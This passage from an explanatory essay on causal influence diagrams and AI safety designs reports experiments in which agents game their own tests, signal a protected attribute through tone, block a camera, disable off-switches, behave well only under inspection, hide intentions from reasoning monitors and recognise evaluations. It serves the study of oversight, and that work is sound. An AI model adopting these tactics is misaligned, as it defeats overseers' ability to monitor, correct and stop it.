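One of the people behind the redesign replied that the absence of a control incentive was never meant to show that a variable is safe from influence, and that they had added "instrumental" to the concept's name to make this clearer. Armstrong answered that the danger goes beyond side effects, because the system can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the variable. He seems to be right, because the incentive analysis assumes that the model of the original user is accurate, and Armstrong and Gorman describe how that model can be systematically wrong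 in a way that favors manipulation.

Everitt and colleagues suggest training the click model on only one post per user, so that earlier posts have not changed the user's opinions. This works if people decide whether to click before the post affects them. The commenter with the panda example notes that this method leaves far less data. Real recommenders make up for missing data by grouping users with similar histories, which makes it hard to tell an original opinion from an influenced one.

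### Answers that make themselves true

A system that only answers questions can also gain by changing the world, if people act on its answers. Suppose a designer rewards such a system for correct forecasts and asks it whether a bank will fail this month. If people read that the bank will fail, they withdraw their money. With some invented numbers:

| Answer | Chance of being right if people read it | Chance of being right if nobody reads it |
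|---|---|---|
| "The bank will fail" | 0.95 | 0.1 |
| "The bank will survive" | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The system earns the most reward by forecasting a failure, which then happens, even if it has no plan to harm the bank. A causal path leads from the answer through the readers to the outcome, which determines the reward.

Stuart Armstrong's counterfactual oracle removes this incentive. After the system answers, a random draw seals, say, one in 20 answers so that nobody reads them until the outcome is known. The designer rewards accuracy only for sealed answers and gives the same fixed reward for the rest. The expected accuracy reward is now 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 for forecasting failure and 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 for forecasting survival, so the system forecasts survival.

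The system no longer has an incentive to cause a bank run, but it could still cause one. If the bank had a 60 per cent chance of failing even if nobody read the forecast, the system would correctly forecast a failure, and publishing that forecast would raise the chance to 95 per cent. The oracle depends on stability as much as the recommender does. Its answers also predict what would happen if nobody read them, so they are least useful when reading them would greatly change the outcome.

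The oracle has a clear advantage over the redesigned recommender. Armstrong and Gorman note that a random future event carries no information about anything the system can affect at present. The hypothetical world in which nobody reads the answer also actually occurs one time in 20, so the designer can collect data on it, whereas nobody can collect data on the recommender's hypothetical users, who have seen political posts and stayed calm.

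### Moving the feedback elsewhere

Two proposals from 2020 break the connection between an action and its reward without using a frozen model. Farquhar and colleagues interpret both as versions of a path-specific objective.

Jonathan Uesato and co-authors proposed decoupled approval for agents that can tamper with their own feedback. The agent takes one action, and the overseer rates another, drawn separately from the same policy. Suppose an agent works half the time and tampers half the time. The overseer would rate work 1 and tampering 0, but whenever the agent tampers, the recorded rating becomes 10. Under ordinary training, work gets 1 and tampering gets 10. Under decoupled approval, the rating for work averages 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.5, and the rating for tampering averages 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5. Tampering inflates both ratings equally often, so work keeps the higher average and training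 makes the agent tamper less.

The protection depends on how the tampering works. If tampering raised only the ratings of tampering itself, work would have an average rating of 1 and tampering an average rating of 5, so the agent would learn to tamper.

David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike studied auto-induced distributional shift, in which a system changes the data it will later receive, as when a recommender makes its users more predictable. Their remedy, context swapping, moves each recommender to a different group of users at every step, so that when one recommender shapes its users, another gets the benefit. This weakens the incentive but does not remove it, because the recommenders eventually return to groups they have had before.

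#### A simulated population of users

Farquhar and colleagues compared context swapping with path-specific objectives in a simulation that Krueger and colleagues built. The simulation has ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who click become more active on the platform, and all users become more interested in the topics they see. Each recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict clicks. Every ten steps, the best recommenders replace the worst, which favours recommenders whose users have become easy to predict.

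The researchers treated preferences as delicate but not activity, because a recommender may fairly earn loyalty through good service. When choosing which recommenders to copy, they scored each one as if users' preferences had followed a baseline. They tried three baselines: the users' starting preferences, a rule that slowly strengthened each user's preference for their favourite topic, and the preferences that would have resulted from random recommendations.

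All three baselines slowed the drift in preferences by similar amounts, though random recommendations did slightly better than the other two. Accuracy did not drop noticeably, user activity changed about as much as before, and training took less than 15 per cent longer. Context swapping seemed to help early on because it slowed learning, but it later made the recommenders more accurate, and preferences ended up drifting more.

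Preferences also drifted when the recommendations were random. They drifted faster under an accurate recommender, whatever its incentives, because accurate recommendations repeatedly show people the same topics. The drift results from the simulation's assumption that people grow more interested in whatever they see, so the simulation cannot show how unstable real preferences are. But it does show that much of the drift can remain after a designer removes the incentive. The researchers could not say how much drift would be acceptable because they had no account of what makes preferences good.

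### MONA: one step of optimisation, with foresight from an overseer

A path-specific objective protects only the variables that the designer has marked as delicate. *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), from a Google DeepMind team also led by Sebastian Farquhar, instead removes everything beyond the present step from the objective. It is designed to prevent multi-step reward hacks, which need at least two steps, none of them enough alone. For example, an agent might first weaken a test and then pass it.

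An ordinary agent at step i learns to maximise its total future reward, rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + r_T. A MONA agent maximises

rᵢ + approvalᵢ,

where the approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn to make plans that take many steps, but only if each step looks useful to the overseer at the time.

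In the diagrams, an ordinary agent can have an instrumental control incentive on every later state and reward, while a MONA agent can have one only on the immediate state, the immediate reward and the approval. The MONA agent may therefore still have reason to mislead the overseer about the present step, but it has no reason to prepare a hack whose reward comes later.

#### Writing tests and then passing them

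The team tried this with Gemini 1.5 Flash on programming problems. Gemini first wrote ten tests for a problem, and another model rated whether they were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. Gemini then wrote a program and earned reward for passing its own tests. Both training methods used the same ratings, but ordinary training also gave the test-writing step credit for the reward earned by the program.

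After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to cheat. When asked to sort a list, it wrote ten identical tests that used an already sorted list, and a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function. Across ten training runs of each kind, the MONA agents received less training reward but did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

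The researchers had told the model it was a "bad programmer" who should write incorrect solutions, because it was otherwise too good at these problems for training to improve it. They acknowledge that this instruction may have affected what it tried during training.

#### Loan applications

The loan task combines reward hacking with the problem of protected attributes. The model reads an application for a $5,000 loan and summarises it without mentioning the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalises any reference to it. The model then accepts or rejects the application from its summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, with Welsh applicants accepted and English ones rejected, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and an incorrect one −1, so the best possible average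 score without nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

The ordinary agents scored above 0.4, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. They had learned to convey nationality through tone. When two applications differed only in nationality, an ordinary agent described the English applicant's finances in more doubtful terms. When the researchers switched only the nationality on applications, the ordinary agents' scores fell sharply. The MONA agents scored about 0.4 with or without the switch.

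Here the model created its own proxy by slanting a summary, which led to a better-rewarded decision later, whereas a classifier can find proxies among its existing inputs. Under MONA, the reward for the later decision did not count toward the summary, so it no longer reinforced the slant.

The monitor's penalty did not cause the ordinary agents to hide nationality. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed its sign and rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The model still used tone, probably because it tended to avoid the subject before this training began.

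#### Blocking the camera

The third environment is a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. The agent earns a point per box, so it can score twice by first pushing a box in front of the camera. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports the final rates from data that the MONA team released:

| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Pushed in one box as intended |
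|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

MONA could have achieved this just by keeping the agent from discovering the trick. To check, the team started MONA training from an agent that always blocked the camera, and the agent unlearned the habit. So MONA also worked in the harder case where the agent has already found a hack, at least in a grid of 16 squares.

In the grid, the agent blocked the camera more often when it optimised over a longer horizon. When it took two or three boxes to block the view, hacking appeared only at longer horizons. A designer who doesn't know what the hack is therefore cannot know how long a horizon is safe.

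#### Where the approval comes from

MONA loses its protection if the approval depends on results. In one version of the loan task, a frozen copy of the model made a decision from the summary, and the researchers used the outcome of that decision as the approval instead of a rating of the summary. The agent could no longer coordinate with its own later step, but it could still influence the frozen copy, and it again learned to signal nationality through tone.

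The team ranks ways of producing approval by how much they depend on outcomes. Approving only actions that would help the overseer carry out their own plan is the safest option and the most restrictive. The team expects that the overseer will often do better to predict how useful an action will be if the agent carries on, which allows plans that the overseer could not have devised. Handing the prediction to a more capable forecaster, such as a prediction market, is riskier. Traders could notice the slant in a loan summary, predict a high reward and raise the approval, without anyone telling the overseer why. In the option that depends most on outcomes, the overseer waits for the real outcome, and MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

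#### Performance cost and limits

MONA agents will usually earn less total reward than ordinary ones because they don't optimise it. The team's example of what could be lost is move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. MONA agents can still exceed the overseer's own level, however. If the approval correctly reflects how well an expert would do from each resulting state, the MONA policy does at least as well as the expert and can do better.

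MONA does not rule out a hack that needs only one step. In the programming task, for example, an agent could write a program that looks up the expected answer to each test. The designer therefore has to make the steps small enough for the overseer to judge each one. MONA also removes only the incentive that comes from its own training, so a model that had acquired a habit of long-term scheming elsewhere could keep it.

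The evidence also has gaps. The language-model tasks had only two steps each. In a fourth environment, where two agents bid in a series of auctions, the team expected ordinary training to produce collusion and MONA to prevent it. The agents trained the ordinary way never settled into collusion, so the comparison couldn't test whether MONA prevents it.

In 2025, the team advised against using MONA on current systems because reward hacks were still easy enough to detect and patch. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 weakens that argument, since it followed a long plan and developed faster than OpenAI's repairs. But MONA would require an overseer to judge every step of such a run, and nobody has shown that this is practical for agents that work for days.

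Heath, an independent researcher, has begun testing whether a learned model could replace the overseer. In the camera environment, he trained simple classifiers to predict intended behaviour and hacking, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval. The best agent never blocked the camera, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and ran most configurations only once. An agent that usually fails at the task has little opportunity to hack it, so he does not treat the absence of hacking as evidence that learned approval is safe. Longer training could produce a competent agent, or one that exploits the classifiers.

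## Stop signals, monitors and tests

A redesigned objective can still produce a system that misbehaves, so designers also want to be able to stop it. They need the system to respond to a stop signal and to gain nothing by influencing that signal. In terms of the four tests, they want a response incentive on the signal but no instrumental control incentive. For a system that acts twice, the relevant part of the diagram is

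early action ⇢ stop signal → later action → reward

The arrow from the signal to the later action must stay, because without it the signal has no effect. The dashed arrow should be removed because it completes a path from the early action through the signal to reward. For example, a delivery robot that earns a point per parcel delivers fewer parcels if someone stops it, so it can earn more by using its early action to block the signal.

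The designer could make the robot indifferent to the stop signal by compensating it for stopping. The compensation must equal what the robot expects to get by carrying on, which changes with the situation. Suppose the robot expects 10 points if it carries on. If it gets 4 points for stopping, it gains by preventing the signal, and if it gets 12, it gains by provoking it. Everitt and colleagues mention that another research group has used causal influence diagrams to design agents that are indifferent to human interventions.

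A supervisor can also force the stop by replacing the system's action with a different one. The stop then doesn't depend on the system cooperating when the signal comes, but the system may still learn to prevent the override.

### How learning algorithms treat an override

Langlois and Everitt (2021) showed in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that whether an agent learns to prevent overrides depends partly on the algorithm that trains it. The standard model of reinforcement learning assumes that an agent performs whatever action its policy picks. To this model they add a rule, P_A(a | π, s), which gives the probability that the agent performs action a in state s when its policy is π. The rule can represent a supervisor who takes over, a limit on a robot's movements or a damaged motor. Because the rule can depend on the whole policy, it can also represent a supervisor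 who inspects a neural network's internal activity before letting the agent proceed.

In their diagram, the decision is the choice of policy, since the agent does not fully control its actions. The override rule has an arrow into each action. It also has an information link into the policy, because the agent can learn about overrides by experiencing them in training. The agent can then gain by changing its surroundings so that overrides become rarer, for example by disabling an off-switch, or by shaping its policy so that the supervisor sees no reason to intervene. The full diagram allows both incentives, but some learning algorithms work as if certain arrows were missing.

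In a small example, a robot reaches a junction where driving on earns 10 points, waiting earns nothing, and either action ends the task. Half the time, a supervisor replaces "drive on" with "wait". Before the junction, the robot can disable the override for a 2-point penalty, which would leave it with 8 points if it then drives on.

Q-learning and SARSA both keep an estimate of the future reward from each action in each state. After every step, they move the estimate for the action just taken towards the reward received plus the value of the next state. They differ in how they value that next state. Black-box optimisers, such as evolution strategies, try many policies and favour the ones with the highest total reward, without keeping these estimates.

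| Algorithm | How it values the next state | Value of the junction with the override on | Disables the override? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | By the best available action | 10 | No |
| Virtual SARSA | By the action the agent's own policy picks | 10 | No |
| Empirical SARSA | By the action the agent actually performs | 5 | Yes |
| Black-box optimiser | Uses only the total reward of the whole run | 5 | Yes |

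Under the first two rules, the estimates leave out the supervisor, because "drive on" is both the best action and the one the policy picks. Disabling the override therefore appears to lose 2 points. Empirical SARSA includes the waiting, so it values the junction at 5 points, which leads to disabling the override for 8.

When choosing its current action, empirical SARSA picks the one with the highest estimated value, without accounting for whether the supervisor will override it. It therefore has an incentive to disable the off-switch but none to obscure its policy. A black-box optimiser has both incentives, and Q-learning and virtual SARSA have neither.

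Whether a learning algorithm ignores such changes depends on which next action its update assumes. Jan Leike and colleagues had earlier suggested that Q-learning ignores them because it is "off-policy", meaning that it learns about a different policy from the one it follows. But virtual SARSA is on-policy and ends up with the same behaviour as Q-learning.

Langlois and Everitt proved that Q-learning and virtual SARSA converge to the policy that would be best if nobody ever intervened. The proof covers agents that store a separate value for every action in every state and keep performing all of those actions. A supervisor who always blocks a dangerous action breaks this condition, so the agent never learns the action's value. Empirical SARSA has no stable policy to converge to under some override rules.

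### Tests in small environments

In one of Langlois and Everitt's tests, the agent first chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and gets the opposite of its choice 10 per cent of the time. Completing the task earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting a flaw in the reward function earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Before letting the agent act in reality, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation, and if the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task for a reward of −3. The published rewards imply these averages for the policies that the algorithms learned:

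| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual SARSA | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Empirical SARSA | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes the task | Exploits | 2.7 |

Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. An agent that chose reality and always completed the task honestly would average 1.8, but none of the algorithms learned to do this. The evolution strategy found the plan with the highest reward, which was to behave well while the supervisor was checking, but it needed far more training data than the others.

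Langlois and Everitt argue that the agents with the worst scores may be the best ones to have. Q-learning and virtual SARSA openly exploit the flaw in the reward function, so the supervisor catches them and learns that the function is wrong.

The other two tests adapt gridworlds by Leike and colleagues. In the first, a supervisor may interrupt the agent on its way to a goal, but the agent can prevent this by pressing a button that disables the off-switch. Empirical SARSA and the evolution strategy learned to press the button. Q-learning and virtual SARSA did not, although some virtual SARSA runs switched back and forth during training. In the second, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which random actions replace 90 per cent of its choices. Q-learning and virtual SARSA drank the whisky, while the other two avoided it.

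An algorithm that ignores overrides therefore also ignores damage to itself. A designer can sometimes get both behaviours right by changing what the agent records. If the agent records the action it chose instead of the one it performed, Q-learning treats the stumbling caused by whisky as part of the environment and learns to avoid drinking it. This works only if the interference depends solely on the state and the policy's choice there, so it would not work for a supervisor who examines the whole policy.

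The diagrams give all these differences from the update rules alone, before any training.

### From gridworlds to language models

Developers mostly train language models with policy-gradient methods, the kind that Turner's essay covers. Langlois and Everitt tried one such method, REINFORCE, in a side experiment where the environment favours actions that the policy gives a low probability. REINFORCE learned a different policy from all the other algorithms and averaged −0.54, compared with −0.46 for Q-learning and both kinds of SARSA, and 0.55 for the evolution strategy. Langlois and Everitt left a precise account of REINFORCE's behaviour to future work, so their results don't directly show how a language model would treat its off-switch.

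Training that rewards a language model for the outcome of a whole run is probably more like black-box optimisation than Q-learning. An early action that prevents an interruption shares the credit for the final result. But, as with tampering, training can strengthen only what the model tries. In experiments on when models abandon a familiar action, *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) found that training on outcomes moved their decisions towards the optimal policy, so they switched more where switching helped and less where it didn't. When the researchers made switching rare in the models' earlier training data, reinforcement learning made it rarer still. This limit is less reassuring for models that try as many approaches as the agents in the Hugging Face incident did.

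Since that incident, OpenAI has put more of its stop mechanism outside the tasks that models work on. A system called Control Room can halt further output from research models within 35 seconds of a stop command, according to OpenAI. The company built it into the infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on each research task having its own shutdown mechanism. This protects the causal link from the command to the stop. But a person or an automated monitor still has to give the command, and whether they do depends on what the model does and writes.

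### Written reasoning as a channel

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act or answer. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) uses "monitorability" for how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its plan to cheat is more monitorable than one that leaves the plan out. As *Monitoring Monitorability* argues, the reasoning only has to reveal the behaviour the monitor is looking for, not faithfully record everything that happened inside the model.

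If the grader sees only the answer, the reasoning affects reward along one path:

reasoning → answer → grade → reward

The path from reasoning through the answer to the grade is useful because it rewards reasoning that leads to good answers. If the grader also reads the reasoning, the diagram gains an arrow directly from reasoning to the grade. The model then has an instrumental control incentive on how its reasoning looks. An optimal policy would write whatever reasoning the grader scores highest, even if that reasoning did not produce the answer.

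Bowen Baker and co-authors at OpenAI reported in 2025 that penalising suspicious reasoning could teach a model to hide its intentions while it continued to cheat. The diagram predicts that this can happen, but not how much training it takes. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), which had contributors from several competing laboratories, warned that monitorability may be fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

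OpenAI's training guidelines of September 2026 recommend that automated graders not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Developers should still penalise attempts to exploit a test environment, basing the penalty on what the model does. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and OpenAI expects them to change.

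#### When graders see the reasoning by accident

This rule is easy to break by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* reports that graders at both OpenAI and Anthropic could see the reasoning during part of the training of several recent models. The review found moderately strong evidence that the mistake did OpenAI's models little harm. Access to the reasoning had no measurable effect on the grades, and a general monitorability score stayed fairly constant.

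But both checks could miss a rare effect. Suppose a model mentions a harmful goal in one of every thousand pieces of reasoning that the grader sees, and the grader marks down only those. Training could teach the model to stop mentioning the goal without otherwise changing its reasoning, so the general score would stay the same. Redwood Research estimated a chance of about 3 per cent that the models had learned to suppress something like this. That estimate is a judgement, based partly on statements from OpenAI that the reviewers couldn't check.

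The review also describes how training on a model's answers can change the way it writes its reasoning, even when the reasoning is hidden from graders. This probably happens because the same network produces both. A diagram that treats reasoning and answer as separate decisions would not show this effect, because it arises from the learning process and not from the task. Reasoning can also become less informative if developers train a model on the output of an earlier model whose reasoning was already hard to monitor.

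#### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

In early 2026, models had little control over their written reasoning. OpenAI and academic researchers tested this by giving models instructions about their reasoning, such as to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" while thinking. Most models obeyed less than 10 per cent of the time, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers made them worse at following such instructions.

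Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reported that in the September results, however, GPT-6 Astra followed such instructions 60.9 per cent of the time when its reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or parts of words) long. The comparable figures were 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. In some tests, Astra also wrote much less reasoning when told that someone was monitoring it.

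OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so it shows Astra's ability to evade monitoring more than its tendency to do so. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. This is encouraging, but if the flags depended partly on written reasoning, some of the drop could come from Astra's reasoning revealing less.

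The cause of the decline is unclear. A grader that reads the reasoning could have caused it, but the decline alone is not evidence that this happened. Astra is also a looped Transformer, an unusual design that runs the same layers of the network repeatedly. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts were alarmed by the design mainly because other companies might take it further, and did not necessarily blame it for making Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Researchers can add the missing path to a diagram once they know the cause, but the diagrams did not predict the decline.

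### When it pays to recognise a test

A system usually can't observe whether its current task is a test, but it may be able to infer this. This fact has value of information if the behaviour that earns the most reward differs between tests and other tasks.

In Langlois and Everitt's simulation test, the evolution strategy averaged 2.7 because its policy could depend on whether the agent was in the simulation. An agent that couldn't tell would have to behave the same way in both places, and its best plan would be to complete the task honestly, for an average of 1.8. Recognising the simulation is therefore worth 0.9. This value would fall to zero if the designer repaired the reward function so that exploiting the real task gave no more reward than completing it.

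A developer can create the same kind of value by accident. If training penalises misbehaviour only in situations that look like tests, an optimal policy behaves well in those situations and does whatever gets the most reward in all others. The Redwood Research post *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that training on honeypots (tests that tempt a model to misbehave), or on examples that resemble them, might make a model more aware of being evaluated.

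#### What the measurements show

Apollo Research and OpenAI first published the best-known measurement, from the training of OpenAI's o3, in September 2025. During one stretch of reinforcement learning, the share of runs in which the model wrote that it was in an alignment test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent on alignment tests and stayed at zero on capability tests. The training in this stretch included no alignment tests and came before any safety training.

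*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a March 2026 follow-up by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI, examines a broader habit called "metagaming". This is reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor a task when the task description doesn't specify it. Metagaming increased on tests of both alignment and ability, and in newer models. Longer reasoning does not explain the increase, because metagaming rose even in a test where the amount of reasoning hardly changed.

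One comparison fits the value-of-information analysis well. The researchers told the model that it was taking a test and that scoring above a certain threshold would block its deployment. In a second version, scoring below the threshold would block it. Reasoning about the evaluation increased over training only in the first version, where getting a high grade and being deployed require different answers. In the second version, correct answers serve both aims, so the model has little to gain from working out the test's real purpose.

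The diagram predicts this difference between the versions, but not the rise in awareness itself. A diagram of o3's training at that stage contains no alignment tests, so recognising one could not have earned any reward. The model must have generalised from tasks in which thinking about the grader did earn reward. In many of the alignment tests, the rate of misaligned actions rose or stayed similarly high even as metagaming increased. In the finished o3, however, recognising a test did affect how often the model misbehaved, according to the 2025 study.

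Later training, which included safety training, had very different effects from one test to another:

| Test | Metagaming, before and after | Misaligned actions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% → 58.3% | Not given |
| Deliberately scoring badly | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |

The result for falsifying a log looks like a success, but the researchers cannot yet tell whether the model stopped thinking about oversight or only stopped writing about it. In ordinary use, reviewers confirmed metagaming in about 0.01 per cent of sampled internal coding conversations at OpenAI and 0.03 per cent of sampled ChatGPT replies. The two rates come from different models and aren't comparable. All of these figures count only what a model writes, which is itself hard to count. During o3's training, words such as "watchers"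 and "scoreboard" increasingly came to refer to possible graders, and the researchers needed extensive manual review to notice.

The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's September guidelines also call for developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set thresholds that block further progress. Such a threshold can put pressure on written reasoning, because a developer who keeps adjusting the training until the count of recognised tests falls below it may select a model that recognises tests without writing that down.

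## Checking a design before deployment

A designer can run the four tests on a new system before anyone trains it, and again whenever the design changes. The work has six steps:

1. Name the decision and the training objective. The objective is whatever training increases, even if the product description gives a different purpose.
2. List the variables that the system observes or that affect the objective, and draw the causal arrows between them.
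3. Mark the variables that need protection. The system should not use some of them, such as ethnicity, and should not steer others, such as a user's opinions.
4. Run the four tests on every variable, including the unmarked ones.
5. For each unwanted incentive, find the path that produces it and remove an arrow on that path, by changing what the system sees or how it earns reward.
6. Run all the tests again, because removing one incentive can create another.

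*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), by Tom Everitt, Ramana Kumar, Victoria Krakovna and Shane Legg, gives two rules for drawing the arrows. First, the arrows must show every causal influence between the variables and nothing else. Second, the diagram must not show two variables as d-separated given certain others if the two still carry information about each other once those others are known. Following the second rule often means adding an unmeasured variable that explains why two observations tend to agree.

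The designer still has to choose how finely to divide the diagram into nodes. A standard diagram of reinforcement learning has one node for the whole state of the world, including the reward function. Giving the reward function its own node makes the path for reward tampering visible. A finer diagram is harder to read, so it makes sense to split a node only where part of what it represents needs protection.

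### A loan adviser

Suppose a bank trains a program that receives each loan applicant's postcode and income and recommends lending or refusing. A loan officer forms a belief about whether the applicant can repay, and the recommendation is rated 1 if it agrees with that belief and 0 if it doesn't. The program's decision is the recommendation, and its objective is the rating.

The bank assumes that ethnicity affects where people live, that the area affects their ability to repay (through local jobs, for example), and that this ability shows in their income. The officer's belief depends on the applicant's ability and also on the advice, which the officer reads first. The arrows are:

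- ethnicity → postcode → ability to repay → income
- ability to repay → officer's belief → rating
- advice → officer's belief
- advice → rating
- postcode → advice and income → advice (the information links)

The bank marks ethnicity as something the adviser should not use and the officer's belief as something it should not steer.

Both inputs are requisite. Starting at the rating, we can go back through the officer's belief to ability, and from there either back to postcode or forward to income. The minimal reduction is therefore the same as the full diagram, and the tests give these results, where "yes" means that the diagram admits the incentive:

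| Variable | Value of information | Response incentive | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Postcode | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ability to repay | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Income | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Officer's belief | Not defined | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rating | Not defined | No | Yes | Yes |

Ethnicity has no value of information because the adviser already sees the postcode, which blocks the only path from ethnicity to the rating. But the arrows lead from ethnicity through postcode to the advice, so ethnicity has a response incentive, as race did in the grade example.

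The instrumental control incentive on the rating is trivial because the rating is the objective. The instrumental control incentive on the officer's belief is the second problem. Every variable has value of control, so checking for it here mainly helps the bank look for arrows missing from the diagram. For example, if the adviser could also chat with applicants about how to report their income, the bank would need an arrow from the adviser's messages to income.

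#### Stopping the adviser from persuading the officer

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate what these incentives could do. Half the applicants belong to group A and half to group B. In group A, 80 per cent live in the north of the city, compared with 20 per cent in group B, and everyone else lives in the south. In the north 90 per cent of applicants can repay, compared with 50 per cent in the south. Income is high for 80 per cent of those who can repay and low for 80 per cent of those who can't. An officer who checks an application always judges it correctly. But refusing a loan feels safe, so in 60 per cent of cases where the adviser recommends refusal, the officer accepts the recommendation without checking.

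A northern applicant with a low income has a 69 per cent chance of being able to repay. The adviser's expected rating is 0.69 if it recommends lending and 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.31 = 0.72 if it recommends refusal. The policy that maximises the expected rating therefore recommends refusing a person who could probably repay. If the officer's belief stayed as it would have been after a recommendation to lend, the expected rating for recommending refusal would drop from 0.72 to 0.31, which confirms that the adviser gains by changing the officer's belief.

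The bank can remove the arrow from advice to belief by having the officer record a judgement without reading the advice. Software then produces the rating by comparing the judgement with the advice. Recommending a loan to the same applicant now earns 0.69 and refusing earns 0.31, so the adviser recommends the loan. The counterfactual oracle uses the same idea, since it earns reward only for answers that nobody reads. Officers could still read the advice on applications that don't count towards training. It might still sway them, but that wouldn't increase the adviser's reward.

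Rerunning the tests shows that the adviser now has a reason to predict what the officer will think. The officer's belief is no longer downstream of the advice, so the test for value of information now applies to it, and the diagram allows it to have that value. The incentive is harmless as long as officers judge only ability. If they also meet applicants and are prejudiced, the diagram needs an arrow from ethnicity to the officer's belief. Ethnicity then has value of information even when the adviser sees the postcode, because knowing it would help the adviser match the officer's prejudice.

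#### Removing the postcode

The response incentive on ethnicity remains. Hiding the postcode from the adviser would not remove it, because the path from ethnicity through postcode, ability and income to the advice would still exist. Hiding the postcode would also unblock the path from ethnicity to the rating, so ethnicity would gain value of information. The table shows the best policies when officers judge without prejudice and without reading the advice.

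| What the adviser sees | Average rating | Loans recommended, group A | Loans recommended, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode and income | 0.85 | 90% | 60% |
| Income | 0.80 | 69% | 55% |
| Income and ethnicity | 0.81 | 100% | 55% |
| Nothing | 0.70 | 100% | 100% |

Hiding the postcode cuts the gap between the groups from 30 percentage points to 14 and lowers the average rating by 0.05. The value of information for ethnicity is now only 0.01, but even a gain that small for the system can greatly change outcomes for the people it judges. If the adviser could infer ethnicity from some other input, such as a first name, its best policy would be to recommend a loan for everyone in group A, and the gap would grow to 45 points.

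Hiding income as well removes the response incentive, but the adviser then recommends every loan, which is no use to the bank. The tests can't determine what the bank should do. As in the Berkeley case, they treat every path alike, although many people would consider ability to repay a fair basis for lending. Everitt and colleagues leave a test for particular paths to later work, but they note that a designer can adopt any other definition of unfairness and check whether it holds under every optimal policy.

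### Software and comparisons of designs

A designer can check a diagram with seven variables by hand. For larger diagrams, the Causal Incentives project offers *PyCID*, a free Python library that checks the graphical criteria automatically once the designer lists the nodes and arrows. If the designer also supplies probabilities, PyCID can compute optimal policies and the effects of interventions, so the same model can show both whether the graph allows each incentive and how large that incentive is. The library's page on the Python Package Index (PyPI) cites a 2021 paper by James Fox and five co-authors.

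The library also handles diagrams with several agents and can find Nash equilibria, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own policy. But according to *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023), its functions for computing incentives are for diagrams with one agent. Development seems to have slowed. In August 2025, Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, listed the last code update as September 2023. This matters less than it would for most software because the criteria haven't changed.

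Researchers have also used diagrams to compare proposals for building safe systems. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* draws about a dozen proposals in one notation, which makes it easy to see where two similar ones differ. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system that outperforms people on a wide range of mental tasks.) For example, in both reward modelling and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a system learns what a person wants. In reward modelling, the person's preferences affect the reward only through their feedback, so the feedback is a possible target for manipulation. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the preferences determine the reward directly and the agent never sees the reward. The person's actions only provide evidence of the preferences and contribute to the shared task.

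Another proposal in the comparison is debate, in which two systems argue about a question and the one that convinces the user earns the reward. The user can therefore reward advice on climate policy without waiting decades to find out whether it was right. But the diagram has a path from each system's statements through the user's judgement to its reward. This influence on the user is intended, but the diagram doesn't show whether true arguments persuade the user more easily than false ones, so the designers of debate have to find that out in some other way.

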